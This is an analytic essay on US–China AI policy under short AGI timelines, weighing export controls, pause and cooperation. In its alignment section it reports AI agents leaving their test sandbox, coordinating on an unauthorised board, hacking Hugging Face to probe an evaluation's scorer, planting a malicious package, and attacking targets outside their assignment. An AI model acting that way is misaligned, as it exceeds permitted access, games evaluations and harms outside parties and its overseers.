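# If Dangerous AI Is Near and Nobody Can Control It: Pause, US–China Cooperation or Chip Denial

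## The two premises and the policies in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build it, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete with them. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that such systems need. Officials first defended the restrictions on military grounds. As more people came to expect AGI within a few years, many of them began to see the restrictions as a way to decide which country builds it first.

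The dispute is over which policy towards China follows if AGI is near and nobody knows how to make it reliably do what its developers intend. Some conclude that the United States should keep AI chips from China, because a larger American lead would leave time for safety work. Others accept the same premises but conclude that the two countries should stop development or cooperate, because a country would gain little by being the first to build a system it cannot control. Several proposals try to combine the two approaches.

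Which policy is best depends on both premises. If AGI is decades away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and a halt today would give up benefits to avert a danger that researchers can barely study yet. If developers already know how to control AGI, the main reason for a pause disappears, leaving an ordinary contest over a powerful technology. People also hold each premise with different degrees of confidence. A one-in-ten chance of AGI by 2030 might justify preparing an agreement with China but not a halt now.

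### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. It is hard because developers of modern systems train a large network on data and reward the behaviour they want, rather than writing its goals line by line. They then infer from tests what the network has learned, but good behaviour in a test may not carry over to other conditions.

The outcome people fear most from a failure of alignment is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct it. Engineers who switch off a program after it does something forbidden have not lost control of it in this sense. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because such a system might foresee and defeat attempts to switch it off.

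American government documents now use that word differently. Executive Order 14434 replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in official usage, according to a footnote in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That document comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, and uses "SI semiconductors" to mean chips for AI of any kind.

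Compute is the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. Governments can restrict it more easily than ideas or code, because only a few firms design the best chips or make the machines that print them. Denial, the policy at the centre of the dispute, means blocking China's access to advanced AI chips, including remote access, and to chipmaking tools, in order to slow its AI.

Racing, unlike chip denial, means developing AI as fast as possible to be first, and accepting less safety work as a result. A country can withhold chips from its rival and use the time it gains for testing instead of racing, or it can race while still selling its rival chips.

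In a unilateral pause, one country or company stops frontier development (work on the most capable systems) whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's temporary halts to parts of its training in 2026 were unilateral. In a conditional pause, each side stops only if the other verifiably does so too. Critics often object that a pause would hand the technology to China. This is a serious objection to a unilateral pause, but it counts against a conditional one only if China could break the agreement without the United States noticing in time. Cooperation is broader than either kind of pause because it includes arrangements under which both countries keep developing, such as the channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026 after a summit between Trump and Xi.

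### How near is AGI?

Much of the case for short timelines rests on one measurement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon". This is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours.

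Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles differ. METR's January table implied a doubling every 89 days since 2024. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has long argued that AGI may come soon, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so a system that manages 16-hour tasks would manage tasks of about 128 hours, or three working weeks, a year later. This extrapolates a trend whose latest points METR itself distrusts. The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, well below what an employer would expect from a skilled worker.

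Forecasters who turn such trends into dates disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts a narrow milestone, an AI system that builds its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder reported in May 2026, in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*, that he gave this about a 30% chance by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. The crowd's date on the forecasting site Metaculus also depends on the definition. In the site's July 2026 list of questions, it was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032, about four years later, for the "first general AI system".

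The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), one of its papers, uses a much stricter definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

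That median leaves room for major advances before mid-century. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, with some of that probability falling much earlier. The word "every" also pushes the date back, because a system could take over most AI research, and so speed up later progress, while still falling short of the best accountants or editors. The institute also doubts its own panel, writing in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

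Definitions probably do not explain the whole gap. Many well-informed people doubt that success on measurable tasks will turn into competence across whole professions. The timing premise may therefore be right, and a government would be unwise to ignore it, but many experts do not accept it. For policy towards China, the most important date may be the earlier one, when AI can do most of the work of improving AI, because a lead could then grow quickly and safety work would have less time to catch up.

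### Is alignment unsolved?

The best evidence comes from accidents. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

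OpenAI had been evaluating the agents' hacking skills. METR investigated separately and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

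This was a failure of alignment in the plain sense. OpenAI wanted the agents to stay inside the test, and hundreds of them acted together outside it. It was not loss of control as defined above, because OpenAI could still act against the agents once it knew. More troubling, the company took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own systems. However, breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked the agents to do, so a hacking test is an unusually poor measure of their restraint.

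On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). One model, Mythos 5, put a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's staff had misconfigured the evaluations, which partly explains the breaches but not why the models went through with attacks on real targets.

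A controlled test by Britain's AI Security Institute avoids some of these ambiguities. The institute ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation and with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, against targets outside its assignment. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The rise does not prove that newer models are more inclined to overstep, because a more skilled model will complete more of the attacks it attempts. Still, anyone worried about control has reason for concern, because the overstepping persisted while the skill to do damage grew.

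On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters was relaying the Wall Street Journal, so this is a second-hand account of a company's private tests. If the account is right, the tests found the problem, and OpenAI gave up the launch because it had no fix ready in time.

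It is less clear what these incidents imply about superintelligence. None of the models was superintelligent, and METR's account of the July attack describes agents preoccupied with a score rather than with escaping human oversight. Engineers can also fix a badly configured test and learn from each incident. But in these cases people could work out afterwards what the models had done and stop them, an advantage they would lose against a far more capable system. If developers cannot keep current models within their instructions, they have little reason to be confident that the same methods will control a superintelligence.

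So developers have not solved alignment as of late 2026. These incidents provide little evidence about whether they could solve it before AGI arrives, or how much extra time would help. The case for denial depends on extra months being useful, while advocates of a pause tend to think that a lead would give developers too few of them.

### What the United States withholds from China

American policy is less consistent than the word "denial" suggests. The chip controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced limits on China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military uses. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, a late November 2026 history of the controls, calls this the largest change in decades in US policy on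 technology exports to China.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with chips that fell just below the performance limits. In October 2023 the bureau tightened the rules to cover these chips, and extended the restrictions to countries in the Middle East and to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. In December 2024 it restricted more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

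These rules governed where chips went and who owned them, but did much less to restrict who used them. A Chinese company could still rent time on Nvidia chips in another country. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with limits that varied by country, and controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it put nothing comparable in place for 18 months.

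Meanwhile, data centres spread through South-East Asia, and Chinese companies rented computing power from them. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. A denial policy that ignored renting would miss a large and growing share of the computing capacity it was meant to keep from China.

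The administration also loosened direct sales. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line, with the US government taking a 25% fee, as a legal summary on JD Supra records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Until then officials had started from a presumption that they would refuse such licences. Now they would judge each application on its merits, if the chip stayed under two technical ceilings and the seller met several conditions:

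- Exports to China and Macau of a given chip may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers.
- An independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance before they leave the country.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

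Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the change on the ground that controlled sales would ["strengthen the American technology ecosystem"](#).

 His statement, which the bureau published with the rule, also held that export controls should change as technology does.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved licences to ship nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee and reported by Reuters. But The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that in August Nvidia put its revenue from sales to Chinese data centres near zero, and by late November the company had stopped selling licensed H200s.

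Smuggling undermines chip denial. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, telling the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips. Nobody has a reliable public count of the chips that Chinese companies can use, so it is hard to judge how well denial has worked.

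The Commerce Department acted to restrict the renting of chips on 16 November 2026, and its rule took effect three days later. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies a large amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's peak arithmetic speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips, so the limit is low enough to cover any serious training run.

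The rule also covers chips already in place. A data centre that was serving Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions. Sellers need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, but most sales to American-owned companies there are exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the department also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

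The rule is weaker than a ban because the Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many it grants, and because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those run by online shops and social media companies. The rule's legal basis is also open to question. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations, and it had backed a bill to give it authority over the practice. Congress has not passed that bill. The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the rule.

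Congress may soon go further. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require that advanced chips sent abroad be trackable. The Match Act would have American officials first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking tools, then impose controls on foreign firms' sales. None of the bills was law yet, and the Commerce Department could still allow or block most chip exports without asking Congress.

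## Why advocates of restraint think chip denial makes the danger worse

Some advocates of restraint, whether through a pause or looser cooperation, also oppose chip denial. In steps, their argument is:

1. AI capable of causing a catastrophe may arrive within a few years.
2. Neither the United States nor China knows how to control it.
3. An uncontrolled system would harm both countries, whichever of them built it.
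4. Withholding chips makes each country hurry and trust the other less.
5. Chip denial therefore raises the danger for both, and a pause or cooperation would be better.

The published arguments are strongest on the damage a race would do. They offer less support for the claim that withholding chips causes a race, because most of their authors write about racing and mention chip controls only in passing.

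### A race that the winner would also lose

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage in AI by "scaling quickly" and blocking its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, replied in *The Hopium Wars* that this "entente" strategy would be disastrous, because China would scale quickly too and both sides would neglect safety. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because both sides would lose as soon as either built AGI that it could not control.

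Tegmark's argument depends on his prediction that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He says most alignment work teaches language models not to say harmful things, which does not show that their goals are harmless. He expects the first AGI to combine language models with other software, such as long-term memory and programming tools, and thinks research on controlling these hybrids has barely begun. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were early hybrids. Tegmark thinks researchers are very unlikely to achieve control in time if companies keep scaling at full speed, but he does not say control is impossible. This leaves open whether slower development would be enough.

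Even if both countries would lose from an uncontrolled AI, one of them might still risk building it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example with invented numbers. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control will build, because 10% is less than 20%.

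The case for racing is weaker if control is less likely, if Chinese dominance would be less terrible than extinction, or if American restraint would make China less likely to build dangerous AI. People who agree about the shared danger can therefore still disagree about racing, often because they disagree about how likely lasting authoritarian rule is and whether it would be as bad as losing control.

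### What a racer has to believe

Katzke and Futerman ask what someone must believe to want a race to superintelligence, rather than trying to settle those probabilities. One belief is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, one so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist. Another is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be extremely dangerous.

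Advocates of restraint argue that a decisive military advantage probably requires a sudden leap in AI capability. If AI improved military power gradually, rivals could keep up with projects of their own, or interfere before the leader was far ahead. But AI is hardest to control during a sudden leap, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail and developers have little time to find new ones. Losing control would also be worse, because a system that could overwhelm China's armed forces could overwhelm America's too. And if China believed that a leap would give America a decisive advantage, it would have a motive to attack an American project before it succeeded.

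Katzke and Futerman claim that losing control is more likely, and its consequences worse, if the racer's beliefs are true, but they do not estimate the probability. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who wants superintelligence first for military dominance. It is weaker against someone who wants to keep chips from China for more modest reasons, such as slowing its military modernisation. Katzke and Futerman accept this, writing that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

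A decisive advantage also might not require a sudden leap. In a footnote, they allow that a leader might pull away gradually, but they consider this unlikely because rivals would see it coming and gradual advances tend to spread across borders. Chip denial is an attempt to stop that spread. If it worked well enough, the United States might gain a decisive advantage slowly, with more time to solve problems of control. But China would still see it coming and would have longer to decide how to respond.

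### Who would control the winner's AI?

Katzke and Futerman argue that even if the United States built superintelligence first and kept it under control, this could still destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. The AI would belong to a few people, perhaps in one company or one part of the national security establishment. If it gave the United States a decisive advantage over other countries, it would also give them a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States, and a coup would become far easier.

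A would-be dictator normally needs soldiers and officials who will obey, and some of them refuse. An AI that simply followed its operators' instructions would remove this obstacle. Some advocates of restraint conclude that a superintelligence would have to respect constitutional principles even when its operators told it not to, and that nobody yet knows how to design such a system or the institutions around it. A race makes this harder because it forces developers to work quickly and in secret, without public debate.

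The objection is valuable because it would apply even if alignment were solved. Better alignment could make the problem worse by giving the operators a more obedient system. But an American victory could still be better than a Chinese one, since China's leaders already face fewer checks on their power. Most of the remedies are domestic, such as laws about who may command a powerful AI and outside oversight of the companies. Withholding chips from China makes the problem worse only if it leads the United States to hurry or hide its work.

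### Is the prize as large as racers think?

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They think progress may be smoother than advocates of racing seem to imagine, with no threshold that gives whoever crosses it power over everyone below. An AI at capability level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15, but not necessarily rivals at level 29. Being first would then be worth little without a long lead, measured as the time the country behind would need to reach the leader's present capability.

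Such a lead may be hard to keep. Rivals can train their own models on a leading model's answers, or steal the model itself. One estimate puts AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, and only the highest level would protect a company against a determined attack by a well-resourced state. A rival that feared being left behind could also sabotage data centres.

Racers can answer that AI might soon do AI research, with each system quickly building a better one, so a small lead could become enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controls the result. They consider none of these points conclusive and lower their estimate of the value of winning only modestly.

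Combined with Katzke and Futerman's argument, this means that the winner of a race may lose control of its AI if progress comes in a sudden leap, and may gain no decisive advantage if progress is gradual. Because the two objections apply to different futures, it would be a mistake to count both at full strength.

One reason to keep chip controls is that a stolen model still takes chips to run, and many more to improve, so a country short of chips would gain less from the theft. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve AI through more efficient algorithms rather than raw computing power. Like smuggling, this shortens the delay that denial can cause, while any damage to relations with Beijing remains.

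### What haste does to safety work

The most practical argument against racing is that it makes stopping harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development stays safe as long as the most capable AI a developer has built does not exceed the most capable AI it could build safely at that time. Much safety research consists of tests that warn developers when they are about to cross that limit. But a warning is useful only to a developer that is able and willing to stop, and a developer that stops during a race loses ground to its rivals.

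OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra mattered only because the company was reportedly willing to shelve the model. A company convinced that a Chinese rival would reach superintelligence a few months later might have gone ahead despite the same results.

If a race doubles the pace of AI development, safety researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Supporters of racing object that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI would slow safety work too. This is partly right, but a race also gives companies more reason to use those models to make AI more capable.

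Alignment would not remove every danger either. The paper lists several other routes to catastrophe, including deliberate misuse by whoever controls an aligned AI and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems as competing companies and governments rely on them more. Preventing these depends partly on laws and international agreements, which better AI models do little to speed up.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, with several programmes led by people who dismissed safety concerns. This supports restraint, but it can also support chip controls, because if fewer developers have enough chips to build a dangerous system, there are fewer chances for a careless developer to build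 one.

### Withholding chips without racing

The arguments so far about haste would apply equally if the United States raced without any chip controls. To reach a conclusion about chips, advocates of restraint must show that chip denial and racing are linked.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a country racing to AGI also has a reason to slow its competitors. But they do not count it as racing when states threaten sabotage to deter one another from building superintelligence, because this would slow everyone. By the same reasoning, a country that withheld chips from its rival and also slowed its own companies would not be racing.

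At least one proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), combines chip controls with domestic regulation of AI companies and international institutions like those that govern nuclear technology. It concedes that the controls would create tension with China and encourage smuggling and independent chip production.

In American politics, however, people usually argue for denial and speed together. Amodei's plan included both. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, of Anthropic, supported export controls and faster construction of American power and AI infrastructure, arguing that hardware will be America's advantage for several years. Chip controls don't logically require speed, but a critic of actual American policy can reasonably object to the combination being proposed, even if a better policy is possible.

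### The case for easing the controls

The direct argument for selling China more chips is that chip controls make a pause harder to achieve. If superintelligence may be close, advocates of restraint want an immediate international halt while people work out how to proceed. They see competition, above all between the United States and China, as the main obstacle, so they think both governments should avoid hostile acts, especially in AI, and they count chip controls among them. In their view, the controls make sense only to someone who is confident that a superintelligence built in America would turn out well and much less confident about one built in China. If nobody can control either, confidence in the American one is unfounded.

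Another argument for easing chip controls applies even if superintelligence is a century away. Countries have a reason to avoid military aggression because aggressors risk being cut off from normal trade. By denying China chips, a basic component of modern technology, in peacetime, the United States has already imposed part of that punishment, so Beijing has less to lose by attacking someone. This argument seems weak in China's case, because China still sells the rest of the world a vast range of goods and would risk that trade in a war.

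The argument from trust is more serious, but easing the controls has a drawback. Selling chips to China would immediately give its companies the computing power to train more capable models, even though the trust might never develop. If an uncontrolled AI is dangerous whoever builds it, a second well-equipped builder adds to the danger unless a pause follows.

Easing chip controls may not look like goodwill either. Washington took a fee on the H200 sales and defended them as good for American industry, so Beijing had little reason to see them as a step towards a pause. To build trust, Washington might do better to offer chips as part of an agreement than to sell them without one.

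### Would denial make China race?

Denial causes a race only if three things are true. First, Chinese leaders respond by pushing harder for AGI, rather than by building chip factories or finding other uses for AI. Second, they can go faster with fewer chips, or at least alarm the United States enough to make it go faster. Third, they would have been more willing to hold back if China had kept getting the chips.

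There is some evidence that the controls push China towards making its own chips. In a poll by the Kent Clark Center, which surveys economists, 63% of respondents, weighted by their confidence, agreed that American controls would substantially raise China's presence in the semiconductor industry over ten years. David Autor of MIT said China's own restrictions on Nvidia chips showed it had decided to end its dependence on American chips. But Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale said her research had convinced her that past controls had slowed China down. Both can be right, since controls can slow China's chip industry now and still lead it to build a larger one later. If AGI is only a few years away, the immediate delay matters more.

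Building a larger chip industry is also different from racing to AGI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that China, largely because of American controls, has concentrated on spreading cheap models that anyone can download and that perform almost as well as the best. If so, denial has changed what China competes for, and may have drawn some effort away from developing the most advanced models. David Feith, who defends the controls in a paper for the Hudson Institute, notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions. That suggests the controls slow Chinese companies, however they affect the government's motives.

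The clearest way chip denial could speed up AI is by forcing Chinese engineers to do more with limited computing power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls may have accelerated Chinese progress in this way. If those engineers publish their methods, American companies can apply them to far larger numbers of chips, so both countries speed up. But the engineers might have found many of the same methods anyway, since saving computing power saves money. The paper also cites historical work that found no substantial evidence that Cold War export controls had much effect on Soviet technology. That is a reason to think denial is ineffective, but it doesn't show that denial provokes a race.

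The restraint side's own view of China creates another difficulty for its argument. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a race for superintelligence almost entirely to people and companies associated with the United States. The chip controls were four years old by then, so if China was still not racing, they had not been enough to make it race.

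Advocates of restraint can reply that smuggling, rented data centres and looser sales rules weakened the effect of the controls, and that stricter ones would provoke Beijing more. The November 2026 rule on remote access may test this. Rendall and colleagues blame the controls themselves less than the idea that a race is under way, and warn that Beijing may feel forced to compete if that idea spreads.

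### What Beijing can see

The distinction between denial and racing matters less if Beijing cannot tell them apart. Chinese officials can read American licensing rules, but they cannot know whether Washington would use a longer lead for safety work or to get further ahead, and American statements encourage them to assume the latter. Amodei proposed blocking rivals' chips in the same passage in which he wrote of "robust military superiority". Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese planner could cite such statements as evidence that the controls are part of a bid for dominance.

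Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how this could become self-fulfilling. When one country appears to be racing, its rival concludes that it must race too and that mutual restraint is hopeless. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no government is certain to race and each can influence the other. Rendall and colleagues reason similarly about chips, and treat the decision to allow H200 sales as a sign that the United States has not consistently chosen to race. Tighter controls would presumably suggest the opposite.

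This is the best argument that denial leads to racing, but the United States could avoid that outcome without dropping the controls. It could give China other evidence of its intentions, for example by limiting its own companies in ways that Chinese officials could check. Without such evidence, Beijing has little reason to believe an American promise to use the lead for safety.

### If alignment is solvable, or one side's AI is safer

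If researchers needed three more years to solve alignment before AI became much more capable, a three-year joint pause would give them enough time, but a one-year US lead would not, even if the United States used all of it for safety work. A longer lead might be enough, so chip denial could then be an alternative to a pause. That would weaken the argument for restraint somewhat, but a pause with a likely end date should also be easier to agree on than an indefinite one.

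Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States stay well ahead so that it could use part of its lead for alignment work and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China to stand by while the United States builds superintelligence, and then to give way to threats or force. They also doubt that Washington would use the lead for safety, given the Trump administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance" and its apparent lack of interest in alignment. Another administration might behave differently, but if timelines are short, the present one may decide.

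The claim that an uncontrolled AI harms everyone also leaves out how likely each country is to build one. Suppose the first superintelligence determines what happens next, and that an American system would escape control 10% of the time and a Chinese system 30% of the time. If the United States has a 60% chance of building it first, the overall risk is 18%. If chip denial raises that chance to 80%, the risk falls to 14%. But if denial also makes both countries hurry, and hurrying raises each system's chance of escape by four percentage points, the risk returns to 18%.

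These invented numbers illustrate what each side needs to establish. Advocates of denial need to show that American developers are safer than Chinese ones and that denial would not erase the difference. The breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 give little reason to assume that American developers are safe, though they do not show that Chinese developers are safer. Advocates of restraint need evidence that denial makes developers more careless, and by enough to outweigh any difference in safety between the two countries' developers.

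### What restraint would involve

Tegmark's alternative is to develop controllable AI for specific purposes, such as medical research and self-driving cars, as fast as possible while holding back AGI. *The Hopium Wars* calls such systems "tool AI". Each country would set binding safety standards for its own companies, as it does for drugs and aircraft. A company that wanted to build AGI would first have to give a numerical guarantee of its safety. Regulators already accept jet engines only if the expected failure rate is below 0.0001% per hour. Tegmark thinks the United States and China would adopt such standards out of self-interest, then cooperate to make other countries follow. But a country that expects AGI to bring a decisive advantage may not settle for tool AI while its rival pursues AGI.

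Rendall and colleagues put more weight on safety research, which each country can begin without waiting for the other. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that finds a way to align AI has a reason to share the method. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it too was safer if Soviet weapons had them. Rendall and colleagues also want Chinese experts included in international forums on AI safety, and suggest that joint research might succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail.

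Washington could share alignment methods and regulate its own companies while keeping every export control in place. Rendall and colleagues do not expect limits on AI development to hold for ever, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They think this makes it more important for both countries to know how to build it safely.

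## Why advocates of denial think a larger lead makes the danger smaller

Many people who want to keep chips from China also fear a race to AGI. They think the danger is greatest when the race is close, because neither country dares to stop, so the United States can reduce the danger by getting further ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave this argument its present form in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dario Amodei used it in his case for chip controls in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they had fewer chips, which is a reason to check his claims carefully but not to dismiss them.

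### Time to stop without being overtaken

Aschenbrenner expects a period in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. He thinks developers may then have to slow down at critical moments. They might wait six months to make sure they can trust a new system, or move much of their computing power from making AI more capable to alignment research. A country with a two-year lead would have time for this, which he calls "cashing in" part of the lead. He thinks a country only two months ahead would almost certainly rush on for fear that its rival was doing the same. Amodei describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to stay comfortably ahead.

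Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rival is four months behind the leader and chip denial halves the speed of its progress. The rival would then need eight months to reach the leader's present capability.

- Without denial, a leader that stopped for six months would fall behind after four.
- With denial, it could stop for six months and still be ahead, though the rival would need only two more months to catch up.
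- A two-year stop would not fit. The rival would draw level after eight months and spend the other sixteen pulling ahead.

After a six-month stop, the leader could rebuild its eight-month lead by working at full speed for six months, because the rival would need two months to match each month of the leader's progress. A two-year stop would be possible only if denial cut the rival's pace to a sixth of the leader's, or if the rival started a year behind.

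The policy therefore suits people who, like Amodei, think that months of extra safety work would make a large difference. He considers misalignment a serious risk, but does not think anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable. In a note to the essay, he writes that denial could hold China back for a few years at most, because China would eventually build its own chips.

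The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. If the rival in the example were really two months behind, denial would give the leader a lead of four months instead of eight, and a six-month stop would end with the rival ahead. A cautious government would have to stop for less time than its best estimate of the lead allowed.

### How a shortage of chips becomes a lead

Amodei explained why he thought chips mattered so much in an earlier essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). DeepSeek had just released models that came close to the best American ones at a lower cost, and many people concluded that the export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's AI progress.

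Amodei replied that falling costs were normal. More computing power makes models steadily better, and engineers keep finding ways to train an equally good model for less. He guessed that the cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. Companies spend the savings on building a smarter model instead of buying fewer chips, he argued, because a smarter model is worth so much. When both countries learn a more efficient method, the one with more chips can still train the better model.

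His guess gives a rough way to convert chips into time. Suppose that both countries know the same methods, that costs fall fourfold a year for both, and that the rival's computing power stays fixed. Then:

lead in years = log(leader's computing power ÷ rival's computing power) ÷ log 4

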